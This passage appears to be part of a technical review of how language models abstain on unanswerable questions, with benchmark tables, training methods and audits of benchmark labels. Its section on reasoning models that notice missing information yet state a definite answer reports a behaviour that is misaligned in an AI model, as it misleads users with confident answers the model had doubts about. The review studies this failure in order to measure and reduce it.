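| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.3% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8% | 17.3% | 12.0% | 14.4% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 30.0% | 24.2% | 4.6% | 16.4% |
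| Gemma 4 26B | 67.7% | 49.7% | 33.7% | 8.4% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2% | 57.5% | 55.3% | 2.1% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.0% | 80.7% | 56.3% | 1.6% | 14.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7% | 57.2% | 44.0% | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.3% | 57.7% | 51.5% | 5.9% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3% | 77.7% | 52.2% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8% | 97.5% | 45.7% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5% | 93.0% | 38.0% | 3.2% | 26.8% |

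Models with similar accuracy can have very different false-answer rates. On the questions whose answers were still in the pooled list, Gemini 3.6 Flash got 75.0% right and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 75.3%, but Flash-Lite's false-answer rate was 42 points higher. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest false-answer rate, but it declined a fifth of the questions it should have answered.

The question format made a large difference for some models. When only the instructions mentioned "none", Qwen3-8B answered almost every unanswerable question, even when the questions were asked one at a time. Printing "none of these" as an option cut the share it answered by more than half. For gpt-oss-120b, asking the questions one at a time helped more than printing the option did. Someone who tested only with a printed option would conclude that Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b abstain about equally well.

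Eltahir and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could and otherwise set it to the lowest level, so the models might do better in normal use. A few of the answers counted as false may also be defensible. When three models screened the pooled lists, at least two of them found a second acceptable option for 7.5% of the questions, which is far too few to explain rates above 87%.

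Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest false-answer rate on every benchmark for which Eltahir and colleagues reported pooled abstention results, but its rate was much higher on specialist subjects.

| Benchmark | Type of question | False-answer rate | Accuracy with no answers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Long articles | 17% | 92% |
| RACE | Reading exams | 21% | 93% |
| C-Eval | Chinese exams in many subjects | 24% | 92% |
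| MMLU-Pro | Advanced exams in 14 categories | 31% | 89% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 38% | 81% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Expert medical questions with images | 54% | – |

False answers became more common as the subjects became harder. This may be because a model notices that the right answer is missing from the options if it can work out the answer, but not if it relies on picking the most plausible option. The Qwen models gave false answers to 90–100% of the unanswerable questions on every benchmark, including the easier ones.

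### Current models on hard factual questions

*AA-Omniscience* tests the newest commercial models. Its original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. None are refusal-bait questions. Every question has an answer that the model has to supply from memory, so a wrong answer shows that the model went beyond its knowledge. Refusal-bait questions can only predict this kind of failure, not show it directly.

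The main measure of over-confidence is the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version launched in October 2026, defines as

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate leaves out right answers. In the invented test in the previous section, the selective model got 60 of the 100 answerable questions right, got 15 wrong, and abstained on 25, so its hallucination rate would be 15/40, or 37.5%. A model that always abstains would score a perfect 0%, so the test also reports accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

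Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, published results for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. The table combines these with results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from the benchmark's page. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published ones.

| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
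|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2%* | 50%* | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5%* | 37%* | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65%* | 17%* | 17%* | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | 12%* | 9%* | 57%* | 67 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its max setting, also had a hallucination rate of 50%. The two Gemini models were the most cautious of these. When Gemini 4 Argon didn't give the right answer, it almost always declined to answer, whereas Opus 5.5 and Astra gave a wrong answer in half of such cases.

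The hallucination rate can't be the only basis for choosing a model. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the benchmark, even though its calculated hallucination rate is higher than Opus 5.5's. It gets so many questions right that few are left for it to get wrong, and those are presumably the hardest. Overall, Fable 5.2 answers 12% of the questions wrongly, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Argon answers only 2% wrongly, but it leaves half the questions without a full answer.

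LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. With so few parameters, it probably can't store many of these facts, so its low rate must come mostly from abstaining. Reasoning effort may also matter. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium. This fits the AbstentionBench finding that longer reasoning reduces abstention, though one model is weak evidence.

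The results are still much better than those from the original test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus came first, and even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so Fable 5.2's score of 67 understates the improvement.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

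A model can give a false answer because it misses the flaw in a question, or it can notice the flaw and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues saw reasoning models express doubt while working on a problem and then state a definite answer. Two later studies measured how often this happens.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters mathematics problems that had a flaw, such as a deleted condition. The prompt included instructions to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information or couldn't be solved. The models still abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems. Some failures were false answers, such as a saving calculated using a $9.99 handling charge that wasn't in the problem. In others, the model never finished. For example, when a problem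 used an operation, ⊗, without defining it, one model kept returning to the missing definition until it ran out of space.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had recognised the flaws by interrupting the failed attempts at several points and demanding an immediate answer. In more than half of the unfinished attempts, the model then correctly abstained. The same happened in a smaller but notable share of the attempts that ended in a false answer. Since a model could easily say "I don't know" by chance, the researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the explanations were often correct. But asking for an explanation reveals that there is a flaw, which makes it easier to find than it would be unprompted.

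The researchers also trained probes on the models' internal activity, as Wagner did, but tracked the signal through the reasoning. The probes got better at separating answerable from unanswerable problems as the reasoning went on, and most exceeded 80% accuracy by the end. This shows that the information was available when the models answered. However, by then a model may have written "maybe the problem lacks sufficient information" several times, so the late signal may partly reflect doubts already stated in the text.

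*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how often a model's reasoning explicitly identified missing or ambiguous information with how often the model finally abstained. A model judge read the reasoning to measure the first figure, the detection rate. The questions came from a set of mathematics problems with missing premises and from four parts of AbstentionBench, including medical questions.

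| On questions with missing information | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the gap and abstained | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| Noticed the gap but answered | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| Didn't notice the gap | 54.7% | 47.1% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published rates, assuming that a model abstains only if it has detected the gap. This was true of all 200 abstentions the researchers checked by hand.

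When they noticed a gap, both models answered more often than they abstained, so "erring knowingly" is common, but it accounts for less than half of the failures to abstain. Among the questions each model should have declined but didn't, DeepSeek's model had noticed the gap in about a third and the Qwen model in about 40%. In the remaining cases, the reasoning contained no explicit sign that anything was missing.

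A model may also voice a doubt without concluding that the question is flawed. Reasoning models often question a problem before finding that it is fine, and one that wonders whether information is missing may voice the same doubt about questions with nothing missing. Liu and colleagues found that models were less confident in "I don't know" at the interruption points in failed attempts than in attempts that ended in correct abstention. In the failed attempts, the models may have suspected the flaw without being sure enough to act on it.

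### Prompts

If a model sometimes detects the gap but answers anyway, an instruction may be enough to change the result. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained more often when given a carefully written system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. They didn't think the prompt gave the models any real ability to reason about uncertainty.

Gu and colleagues tested prompting a model to first check whether it has all the information it needs, then say explicitly if something is missing, and otherwise answer briefly. They compared this with two forms of reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

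| Model and method | Noticed the gap | Abstained when it should | Unnecessary abstention | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, unchanged | 45.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| With the prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 0.4% | 89.1% |
| With plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 0.6% | 90.3% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 7.6% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, unchanged | 52.9% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
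| With the prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 1.2% | 94.0% |
| With plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 5.3% | 93.4% |

The prompt roughly tripled abstention on the flawed questions and caused hardly any unnecessary abstention. Without any training, it did at least as well on the flawed questions as plain reinforcement learning. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points for both models, perhaps because the prompt also asked for short answers.

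Prompts that warn of flawed questions don't always work this well. Wagner's instruction to point out false assumptions made Llama-3.1-8B object to more than half of the sound questions. A model can probably check for missing numbers in a mathematics problem more easily than for a false assumption about the world, which it can recognise only if it knows the relevant facts.

### Training

Reinforcement learning for reasoning normally rewards only right answers, which creates the incentive to guess described in the previous section. AbstentionBench provides some direct evidence of this effect. Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of Tülu 3, an open model, saved after successive training stages. Overall, training improved both accuracy and abstention, except on questions with missing context. But the final stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention.

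Both kinds of training that Gu and colleagues tested reward abstention on flawed questions. In Judge-Then-Solve, their own method, the model must first write a short judgement of whether the question contains enough information. If it judges the question unanswerable, it must stop reasoning and abstain. This training raised the DeepSeek model's abstention rate on flawed questions from 18.6% to 88.5% and cut its average reply to them from about 2,600 tokens to 350. However, the model also abstained on 7.6% of answerable questions, up from none before the training.

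After this training, both models abstained in more than 99% of the cases in which they noticed a gap. This rate is not very impressive, because a model that has just written "unanswerable" and must then stop has little chance to do anything else. The Qwen model still failed to notice the gap in 27% of the flawed questions, about the same as with the prompt alone.

The rewards also limit what these models learn. On a flawed question, abstaining earns 1 point and answering earns 0. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining loses 1. A model that can't solve an answerable question therefore scores higher by guessing than by abstaining. The training teaches models to decline flawed questions, but discourages them from admitting when they can't solve an answerable one.

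In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu and colleagues made models abstain more often without retraining them. Their program monitors a model's internal activity with a probe and steers the model towards abstaining when the signal suggests that the question is unanswerable. On the flawed mathematics problems, abstention rose from 17% to 61% for the weakest of the five models and from 54% to 78% for the strongest. Changes in accuracy on answerable problems ranged from −2.5 to +0.7 percentage points. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, so only the model's developer or someone running an open model can use it.

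### Training a model to give up on hard problems

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained models to abstain on answerable problems that the models were unlikely to solve. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and an abstention earned a value c between 0 and 1. Kalai and colleagues proposed the same scale for grading.

Simply adding this reward to ordinary reinforcement learning often failed. With c = 0.4, a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to abstain on every training problem. The cause lies in how this kind of training adjusts a model. For one problem, let p_S be the probability of a right answer, p_F the probability of abstaining and p_E the probability of an error. Ordinary training tries to increase the average reward:

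p_S + c × p_F

Once a model nearly always abstains, it produces too few right answers for training to learn from, and the push back towards solving problems almost disappears. Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, instead increases

(1 − c) × log p_S + c × log(1 − p_E)

The first logarithm falls steeply as p_S approaches zero, so the push toward right answers stays strong even when they are rare. Suppose c is 0.4 and a model abstains 98% of the time, answers correctly 1% of the time, and answers wrongly 1% of the time. In a simplified setup with one adjustable score per outcome, the push on the score for right answers is about 0.006 under the ordinary rule and 0.59 under GracefulRL, roughly 100 times as strong.

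When a model's chance of being right is below c, the ordinary reward favours never answering, while GracefulRL's formula favours answering just often enough that the probability of an error is 1 − c. For example, with c = 0.8 and a 10% chance of being right, a model following GracefulRL's formula should answer on about 22% of tries, which would make it wrong on 20% of them. These occasional attempts give it a chance to improve.

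Arora and colleagues trained a single model with all the values of c and attached a different instruction to each, from "always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure" at c = 0 to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" at c = 0.8. On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and its success rate by 3.1 percentage points.

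The drop in correct answers looks small partly because the model could solve so few of these problems. Under the boldest instruction it got 79.1% wrong, so it solved at most 20.9%, and the cautious instruction reduced its correct answers by at least 15%. If the model attempted every problem under the boldest instruction, then under the cautious one it got about 18% right and 9% wrong, and abstained on about 73%. Every AIME problem has an answer, so all those abstentions count as unnecessary, though nearly all of them replaced wrong answers.

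This model changed its behaviour when the instruction changed, unlike the small models in Moon's experiments, which largely ignored a stated threshold. That suggests models can learn to follow such rules when training rewards them for it. Some of the caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model's average F1 for abstention rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8, although it had trained only on mathematics. An ordinary instruction-trained Qwen model of the same size scored 0.590. But a model that always abstained would score 0.667 on a test where abstaining is correct for half the questions, so these averages don't show how well the trained model chooses when to abstain.

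Caution doesn't always lower the success rate. Arora and colleagues also trained a model to play Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game. Surviving without finishing the puzzle counted as the safe fallback. With c = 0.5, the model solved 77.4% of the puzzles and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model rewarded only for finishing solved 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. The researchers suggest that avoiding risky moves kept the model in positions from which it could still win.

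### A contract search set to miss very little

False answers can also come from a setting that the operator chooses. In *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, Tekin (2026) examined a program that searches contracts for clauses a lawyer might want to check, such as one on governing law. The program uses RoBERTa, an older language model that selects spans from a text and can't write replies. The CUAD dataset has expert annotations for 41 types of clause. The program looks for each type in each of the 102 test contracts, which makes 4,182 questions.

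Experts had marked no answer for 2,938 of these questions, because the contract had no such clause. The program still returned text for 1,335 of them, a false-answer rate of 45.4%. Those 1,335 questions accounted for 19,562 of the 30,464 passages it returned, or about 190 irrelevant passages per contract.

For each possible span, the program calculates

score = start score + end score − "no answer" score

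and returns the span if the score reaches a cutoff. Tekin chose a separate cutoff for each type of clause, using 62 other contracts. The rule was to take the highest cutoff that still found 90% of the marked clauses. For 12 types, no cutoff could achieve this, so the program kept the lowest one available and let through almost anything. Six types of clause ended up with a false-answer rate of 100%. For example, the program returned text for all 95 contracts that had no non-disparagement clause.

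The 45.4% therefore depends at least as much on the decision to aim for 90% recall as on the model. That decision can make sense when a lawyer will read the results and a missed clause would be expensive. But the program found only 82.2% of the marked clauses in the test contracts, short of the 90% target. Its developers may also have trained it on some of the 62 contracts used to set the cutoffs, which would make those cutoffs less suitable for new contracts.

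Clauses on source code escrow, an arrangement for a third party to hold software code, show the effect of the opposite setting. None of the 62 contracts had a marked clause of this type, so the program had no basis for a cutoff and returned no text for it in any test contract. Its false-answer rate was 0%, but it missed all five passages that the experts had marked.

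## How do auditors find wrong labels?

The rates in the previous section assume that the labels are right, but a label can be wrong in two ways. A bait question may have an answer, in which case a model loses marks for answering correctly. For example, a reader who knows that Oslo is in Norway can answer "How many patients did the trial enrol in Norway?" even if the passage names only Oslo. A question labelled "answerable" may also have no answer. If a test stores "212" as the answer to "How many patients completed the trial?" but the passage doesn't say how many did, a model loses marks for admitting ignorance.

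### How wrong labels change the scores

Let e be the share of bait items that actually have an answer. Suppose a model abstains on a share r of the real bait and a share u of the mislabelled items. Then

measured abstention recall = (1 − e) × r + e × u

A perfect model abstains on all the real bait and answers all the mislabelled items, so r = 1, u = 0, and its measured recall is 1 − e. A model that always abstains has a measured recall of 1.

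If a share d of the items labeled "answerable" have no answer, a perfect model abstains on them, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − d and its unnecessary abstention rate can't fall below d.

An invented test has 200 bait items, 20 of which have an answer, and 200 "answerable" items, 10 of which have none.

| | Perfect model | Over-cautious model | Careless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained on real bait (180) | 180 | 171 | 72 |
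| Abstained on mislabelled bait (20) | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Measured abstention recall | 90% | 91.5% | 36% |
| Gave the stored answer, really answerable (190) | 190 | 171 | 190 |
| Gave the stored answer, mislabelled (10) | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Measured accuracy | 95% | 86% | 100% |

The perfect model comes second on both measures. The over-cautious model scores higher on the bait questions because it declines many of the mislabelled ones, whose answers are probably harder to spot. The careless model scores higher on accuracy because it repeats stored answers that the source doesn't support.

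Wrong labels matter more as models improve. Suppose 7% of the bait questions are mislabelled, the rate in a sample from SQuAD 2.0, and two models give false answers to 2% and 5% of the real bait. If both models also answer all the mislabelled questions, their measured false-answer rates are 8.9% and 11.7%. The second model's true rate is 2.5 times the first's, but its measured rate is only about 1.3 times as high.

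For *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators reread questions already labeled "yes" or "no". They marked 9% of the questions from one dataset and 13% from another as unanswerable. One of these questions was whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but its passage never mentions Australia.

*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) corrected a test with 1,082 questions about long PDFs. Fourteen questions labelled unanswerable had a definite answer in the document, and two labelled answerable had none. The imbalance may come from the method, because Zhang mainly examined confident answers from one system that had been marked wrong. This method would tend to miss a question wrongly labelled answerable if the system had correctly abstained on it.

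### The audit of AbstentionBench's labels

Rereading every item in a benchmark of more than 35,000 takes too much work, so auditors often use models to select which ones to read. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for AbstentionBench in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*. They wrote that the benchmark's creators had explained how they derived the labels but hadn't reported a separate check of the finished items.

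They used four models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Three came from the Qwen3 family and one from Olmo-3, and Li and colleagues had trained all four with their own method, which teaches a model to compare two chains of reasoning. They flagged an item if all four models made the opposite decision to its label, either by answering when the label called for abstention or by abstaining when it called for an answer:

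flagged rate = items on which all four models contradict the label / items audited

The audit flagged 3,821 of 35,641 items (10.7%) across 20 subsets. The rate was only 0.9% for school mathematics problems with deleted context and zero for a set of 46 questions about things nobody knows, but it exceeded 10% in seven subsets. Li and colleagues looked for the cause in six of those seven by reading items, the original papers and the code that built the benchmark.

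| Subset | Flagged items | Rate | Main problem reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas (moral_choice) | 445 of 1,367 | 32.6% | The prompt forbids the reply that the label requires |
| Medical questions (MediQ) | 913 of 2,807 | 32.5% | Deleting context often leaves the question answerable |
| Known Unknown Questions | 560 of 3,247 | 17.2% | Labels are wrong in both directions |
| MMLU history | 13 of 78 | 16.7% | The answer options give the answer away |
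| Invented species (ALCUNA) | 532 of 3,500 | 15.2% | The prompt invites outside knowledge |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 389 of 3,500 | 11.1% | Some rewritten questions still have an answer |

The moral dilemmas are the clearest case of wrong labels. In one item, a friend has a van full of stolen art and wants help emptying it. The prompt requires an answer of A or B and rules out openings such as "I cannot", yet the label calls for abstention. All four models picked the option of refusing to help the friend, a sensible answer that is scored as an error because they didn't abstain.

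Some medical and history questions can still be answered after a program deletes their context. In one shortened medical question, the only context left is that a 65-year-old woman has newly diagnosed breast cancer. The question is which operation removes the entire breast, and choosing "mastectomy" from the options requires no patient details. A history question asks what Xuanzang is known for, and one option describes studying and retrieving Buddhist texts from India. Deletion works much better for school mathematics, where the missing numbers usually can't be guessed.

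Some of the other cases are less convincing. The Known Unknown Questions example is about how new technology for reaching extreme ocean depths will affect marine archaeology. All four models discussed the subject, but under the item's label they should have abstained. The question has no single correct answer, so it isn't answerable in the sense used here, but a discussion with caveats isn't a false answer either. Relabelling the item "answerable" wouldn't solve the problem, because it doesn't fit a test with two labels.

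The SQuAD 2.0 example asks how many network technologies existed before 1973, and the passage mentions "about twenty different network technologies". Those words alone don't date the technologies, so a strict reader could defend the label. In the species example, the prompt describes an invented species as unicellular, but all four models replied "multicellular" because its name resembles that of a family of eels. The prompt told them to use their biological knowledge, but they contradicted the supplied text, which is arguably their mistake.

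Li and colleagues also recalculated scores without the moral dilemmas and medical questions. Removing these two subsets raised their 14-billion-parameter model's F1 from about 69 to 78.1 when the prompt mentioned abstention. A rise was to be expected because their own models had contradicted the labels in these subsets most often. They kept the full benchmark for their main results, which avoids choosing the test to suit the model.

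### Why agreement between models isn't proof

Li and colleagues state that a flag doesn't prove a label wrong, and they don't report how many of the 3,821 flagged labels were wrong. Let h be the probability that all four models contradict a wrong label, and m the probability that they all contradict a right one. By Bayes' rule, the share of flagged labels that are wrong is

e × h / (e × h + (1 − e) × m)

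where e is now the share of all labels that are wrong. Suppose e is 7% and h is 80%, and each model makes the wrong decision on 20% of the correctly labelled items. If the models err independently, m is 0.2⁴ = 0.16%, and 97% of the flagged labels are wrong. If they tend to fail on the same items and m is 10%, only 38% are.

Models tend to fail on the same items. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, measured this with three models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. After the researchers shuffled the answers between questions, the figure was 26–27%. On 134 questions, every readable model answer was the same, and it differed from the official answer. Degtiarev and colleagues call these questions "candidates" and leave human reviewers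 to decide whether the labels are wrong.

Their questions had four options, so agreement on the same wrong option was somewhat informative. When the only labels are "answer" and "abstain", there is just one wrong choice, so any two models that get it wrong automatically agree. Degtiarev and colleagues found that their detectors were unreliable on a yes/no benchmark, where models can easily all give the same answer by chance.

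With an ordinary prompt, Li and colleagues' four models each abstained on only 50–53% of the bait, the items whose labels called for abstention. Even with correct labels, all four would answer about 6% of the bait if they erred independently, and about half if they always failed on the same items. The published rates imply that nearly half of the benchmark is bait, so model errors alone could flag between 3% and 23% of all items, a range that easily includes the actual 10.7%.

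Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 7% of the bait labels were wrong in a sample of 100 from SQuAD 2.0. If that rate holds in the SQuAD 2.0 subset, and half of the subset is bait, as in the original test set, then about 3.5% of its items have wrong bait labels. Even if the models caught all of these items, they would make up only about a third of the 11.1% flagged. Some "answerable" labels may also be wrong, and 100 questions is a small sample, but many of the flags are probably model errors.

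Other audits have measured how often people confirm the suspected defects that a model flags. For *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long real-world conversations, a model that hadn't helped build the dataset flagged 443 of roughly 1,530 items as seriously questionable. People who read the flagged items confirmed a defect in between half and three quarters of each group. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), researchers read 100 items that their classifier got wrong and attributed 26 of the errors to the label.

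The auditing program can also be faulty. RealCompanion's first instructions to the auditing model contained two mistakes, and correcting them removed more than 600 objections. An early version of Degtiarev and colleagues' program filled in missing model answers from the answer key, which reduced the 134 unanimous conflicts to 12.

### RefusalBench's checks

After RefusalBench's four model reviewers had voted, an expert in computational linguistics examined 180 approved items from each of its two datasets, ten for each combination of defect and severity. An item passed only if it met five conditions:

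1. The edit followed its instruction.
2. It had the intended severity.
3. It introduced the intended kind of defect.
4. The text was coherent and reasonably natural.
5. A careful model would be expected to answer or abstain as the label said.

The expert passed 93.1% of the single-passage items and 88.3% (159 of 180) of the ten-passage ones. The 93.1% figure probably contains a small error, since 167 out of 180 would be 92.8% and 168 would be 93.3%.

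These rates come from samples and need a margin of error. The Wilson interval for a pass rate p in a sample of n items is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 159 out of 180, this gives (0.883 + 0.011 ± 0.048)/1.021, or 82.8% to 92.2%. For 167 or 168 out of 180, it gives roughly 88% to 96%. The two intervals overlap, so the sample provides only weak evidence that the ten-passage items are worse.

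The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the expert's mistakes. Nobody else reviewed the items, and the expert could see which defect and severity each one was supposed to have. Someone who knows that an item should contain an ambiguity is more likely to find one. The pass rate also isn't exactly 1 minus the share of wrong labels, because an item with a correct label could still fail for awkward wording. Finally, the sample gave each defect equal weight, but the ten-passage dataset contains more of some defects than others.

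The models also favored their own edits on the single-passage questions, approving an average of 91.0% of their own edits and 82.1% of the other models'. Claude 4 Sonnet was again stricter with its own edits than the other models were.

Agreement between reviewers was low on average but varied widely from pair to pair. On the single-passage questions, Muhamed and colleagues report kappas from 0.061 for GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet to 0.442 for GPT-4o and Nova Pro. On the ten-passage items, kappas ranged from 0.116 to 0.230, excluding Nova Pro, which approved too many edits for its kappa to be meaningful.

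Kappa can be low even when reviewers agree on most items, so the paper's low kappa doesn't by itself establish its conclusion that the models applied fundamentally different standards. Suppose two reviewers each reject 5 of 100 items and agree on only one rejection. They give the same verdict on 92 items, but they would agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.16. When most items are good, a low kappa mainly shows that the reviewers disagree about which few are bad. That disagreement is still a serious weakness in a filter meant to catch the bad items. A unanimous vote also can't catch a flaw that all four models overlook.

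### A blinded audit with random controls

A better-designed human audit covers a different kind of test, in which a model turns an ordinary question into a database query. Each question has a reference query that should return the right answer, so a faulty reference query works like a wrong label. One reference query searches for a student called "timmothy ward" in lower case, but the database stores the name with capitals. The query therefore finds nothing, and a model that retrieves the student's phone number is marked wrong.

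*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) used an AI reviewer to examine answers that a strict automatic checker had rejected. The AI reviewer flagged 73 of the 508 questions as probably having a faulty reference query. Two database engineers then reviewed all 73, plus two random control groups of 40 questions each. One group came from questions the AI had examined but not flagged, and the other from questions it had never examined because the checker hadn't rejected any of their answers.

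The engineers saw each question, the database structure and the reference query, but not the AI's labels, the models' answers or which group the question came from. The questions were shuffled, and the engineers had to run each query instead of judging it by eye. Before anyone labelled any questions, the researchers fixed a decision rule. They would count the AI's flag as supported if at least 40% of the flagged questions were faulty and this rate was at least 25 percentage points above that of the first control group. They would count it as refuted if the difference was under 10 points.

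| Group | Questions in group | Reviewed | Faulty | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 73 | 73 | 40 | 54.8% |
| Examined, not flagged | 130 | 40 | 8 | 20.0% |
| Never examined | 305 | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |

The difference was 34.8 points, so the rule supported the flag. But the engineers found a faulty query in only 40 of the 73 flagged questions, and they called another 15 of the questions underspecified. Both control groups also contained faulty queries. Weighting each group by its size gives the rate for the whole test:

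(73 × 0.548 + 130 × 0.200 + 305 × 0.075) / 508 = 17.5%

The 95% interval is 12.2% to 22.8%. By this estimate, the test has about 89 faulty reference queries, and 49 of them are outside the flagged group, so reviewing only the flagged questions would have missed more than half of the errors.

Without the weights, the estimated rate of faulty queries would be 33% (51 of the 153 reviewed). Weighting made an even larger difference in an audit of *MOSAIC* (2026), a test of conversational systems' long-term memory. Only 69% of the reviewed answers were correct, but reviewers had deliberately taken 70 of the 100 items from a group that had failed an automatic check, and such items were rare in the released set. After reweighting, the estimated share of correct answers in the released set was 97.8%.

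The engineers were also more likely to confirm a flag when the AI was surer of it. The AI labelled each case in two separate passes, and a third pass settled any disagreement. The engineers confirmed 91.2% of flags when both passes agreed and neither called the question borderline, 27.6% when they agreed but at least one called it borderline, and 10.0% when the third pass was needed. An auditor with little time could sensibly start with the first group.

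The engineers agreed on whether a question was faulty for 94.1% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.86. They weren't fully independent of the study, because both worked in the researchers' laboratory and knew the hypothesis, and their instructions gave examples of kinds of fault that the AI had already reported. The project lead settled their 13 disagreements. Liu and colleagues also applied the decision rule to each engineer's verdicts separately, and both results supported the flag, with differences of 36.2 and 27.7 points.

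### Adapting the audit to spans and bait

The same design would work for a test of abstention, with random control questions drawn from both labels. Reviewers would see the source, the question and the instructions given to the models, but not the label, the stored span or any model's reply. They would search the whole source and either mark every span that supports an answer or report none. If they saw the stored span first, they would probably check that passage and stop looking.

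Searching the document for an answer is the hardest part. The PDFs in MMLongBench-Doc average 47.5 pages, and a reviewer who finds nothing may have missed the answer. If 10% of the bait questions are wrongly labeled and reviewers find an existing answer 80% of the time, they will detect wrong labels on only 8% of the bait questions. Auditors can measure how often reviewers find an existing answer by mixing span-grounded questions, whose answers are known to be in the document, into the same batch. Dividing 8% by 0.8 then recovers the true 10%. In practice the corrected figure may still be too low, since an answer that the test's builders overlooked is probably harder to find than an ordinary one.

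To catch more of these answers, the auditor can record each reviewer's first verdict before showing them the passages that models or other reviewers consider relevant. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out such a step because showing a model's answer would have revealed which group a question came from. If reviewers can't change their first verdicts, the auditor can still use those verdicts for a blind comparison and use the second round to correct labels.

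Reviewers also need written rules for borderline questions. For *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), researchers searched the web for answers to questions that earlier annotators had unanimously called unanswerable. At first, they agreed on how to classify about 70% of these questions. After discussing common confusions, they agreed on more than 90% of new samples.

Auditors need such a rule for outside knowledge, since the label of the question about Norway depends on whether a reader may use the fact that Oslo is in Norway. They also need one for negation. Reviewers for *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (2023) had to accept anything in the paragraph that wasn't X as an answer to "What isn't X?" By that rule, "In which city did the trial not enrol anyone?" has no answer in the trial note, because Oslo is the only city it names. If a longer version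 mentioned that the drug was made in Bergen, "Bergen" would be an acceptable answer.

The answers "none" and "0" are particularly hard to label. In MMLongBench-Doc, 14 questions beginning "how many" had the answer 0 because the thing was absent, while 56 others were labelled unanswerable, including some of nearly identical form. Zhang's rule accepts "none" or 0 if the place named in the question exists and the thing is verifiably missing from it. For example, "0" is a supported answer to "How many patients enrolled in Bergen?" if the trial report has a complete table of sites without Bergen, but not if the report doesn't list its sites. Zhang recommends having a program confirm that nothing matches, because one item passed two human reviews as an empty set before a mechanical check found a match.

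Reviewers can agree with each other and still apply the wrong rule. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), raters classified models' replies to questions, some of which left out necessary information. Many replies only asked for that information and should have counted as abstentions, but the raters usually marked them as incorrect. On the 19 such replies that two raters both saw, they agreed on the wrong label every time. A later check against the written categories changed 247 labels to abstentions. An auditor can catch this kind of error by comparing the first few dozen labels with the written rules before the rest of the review begins.

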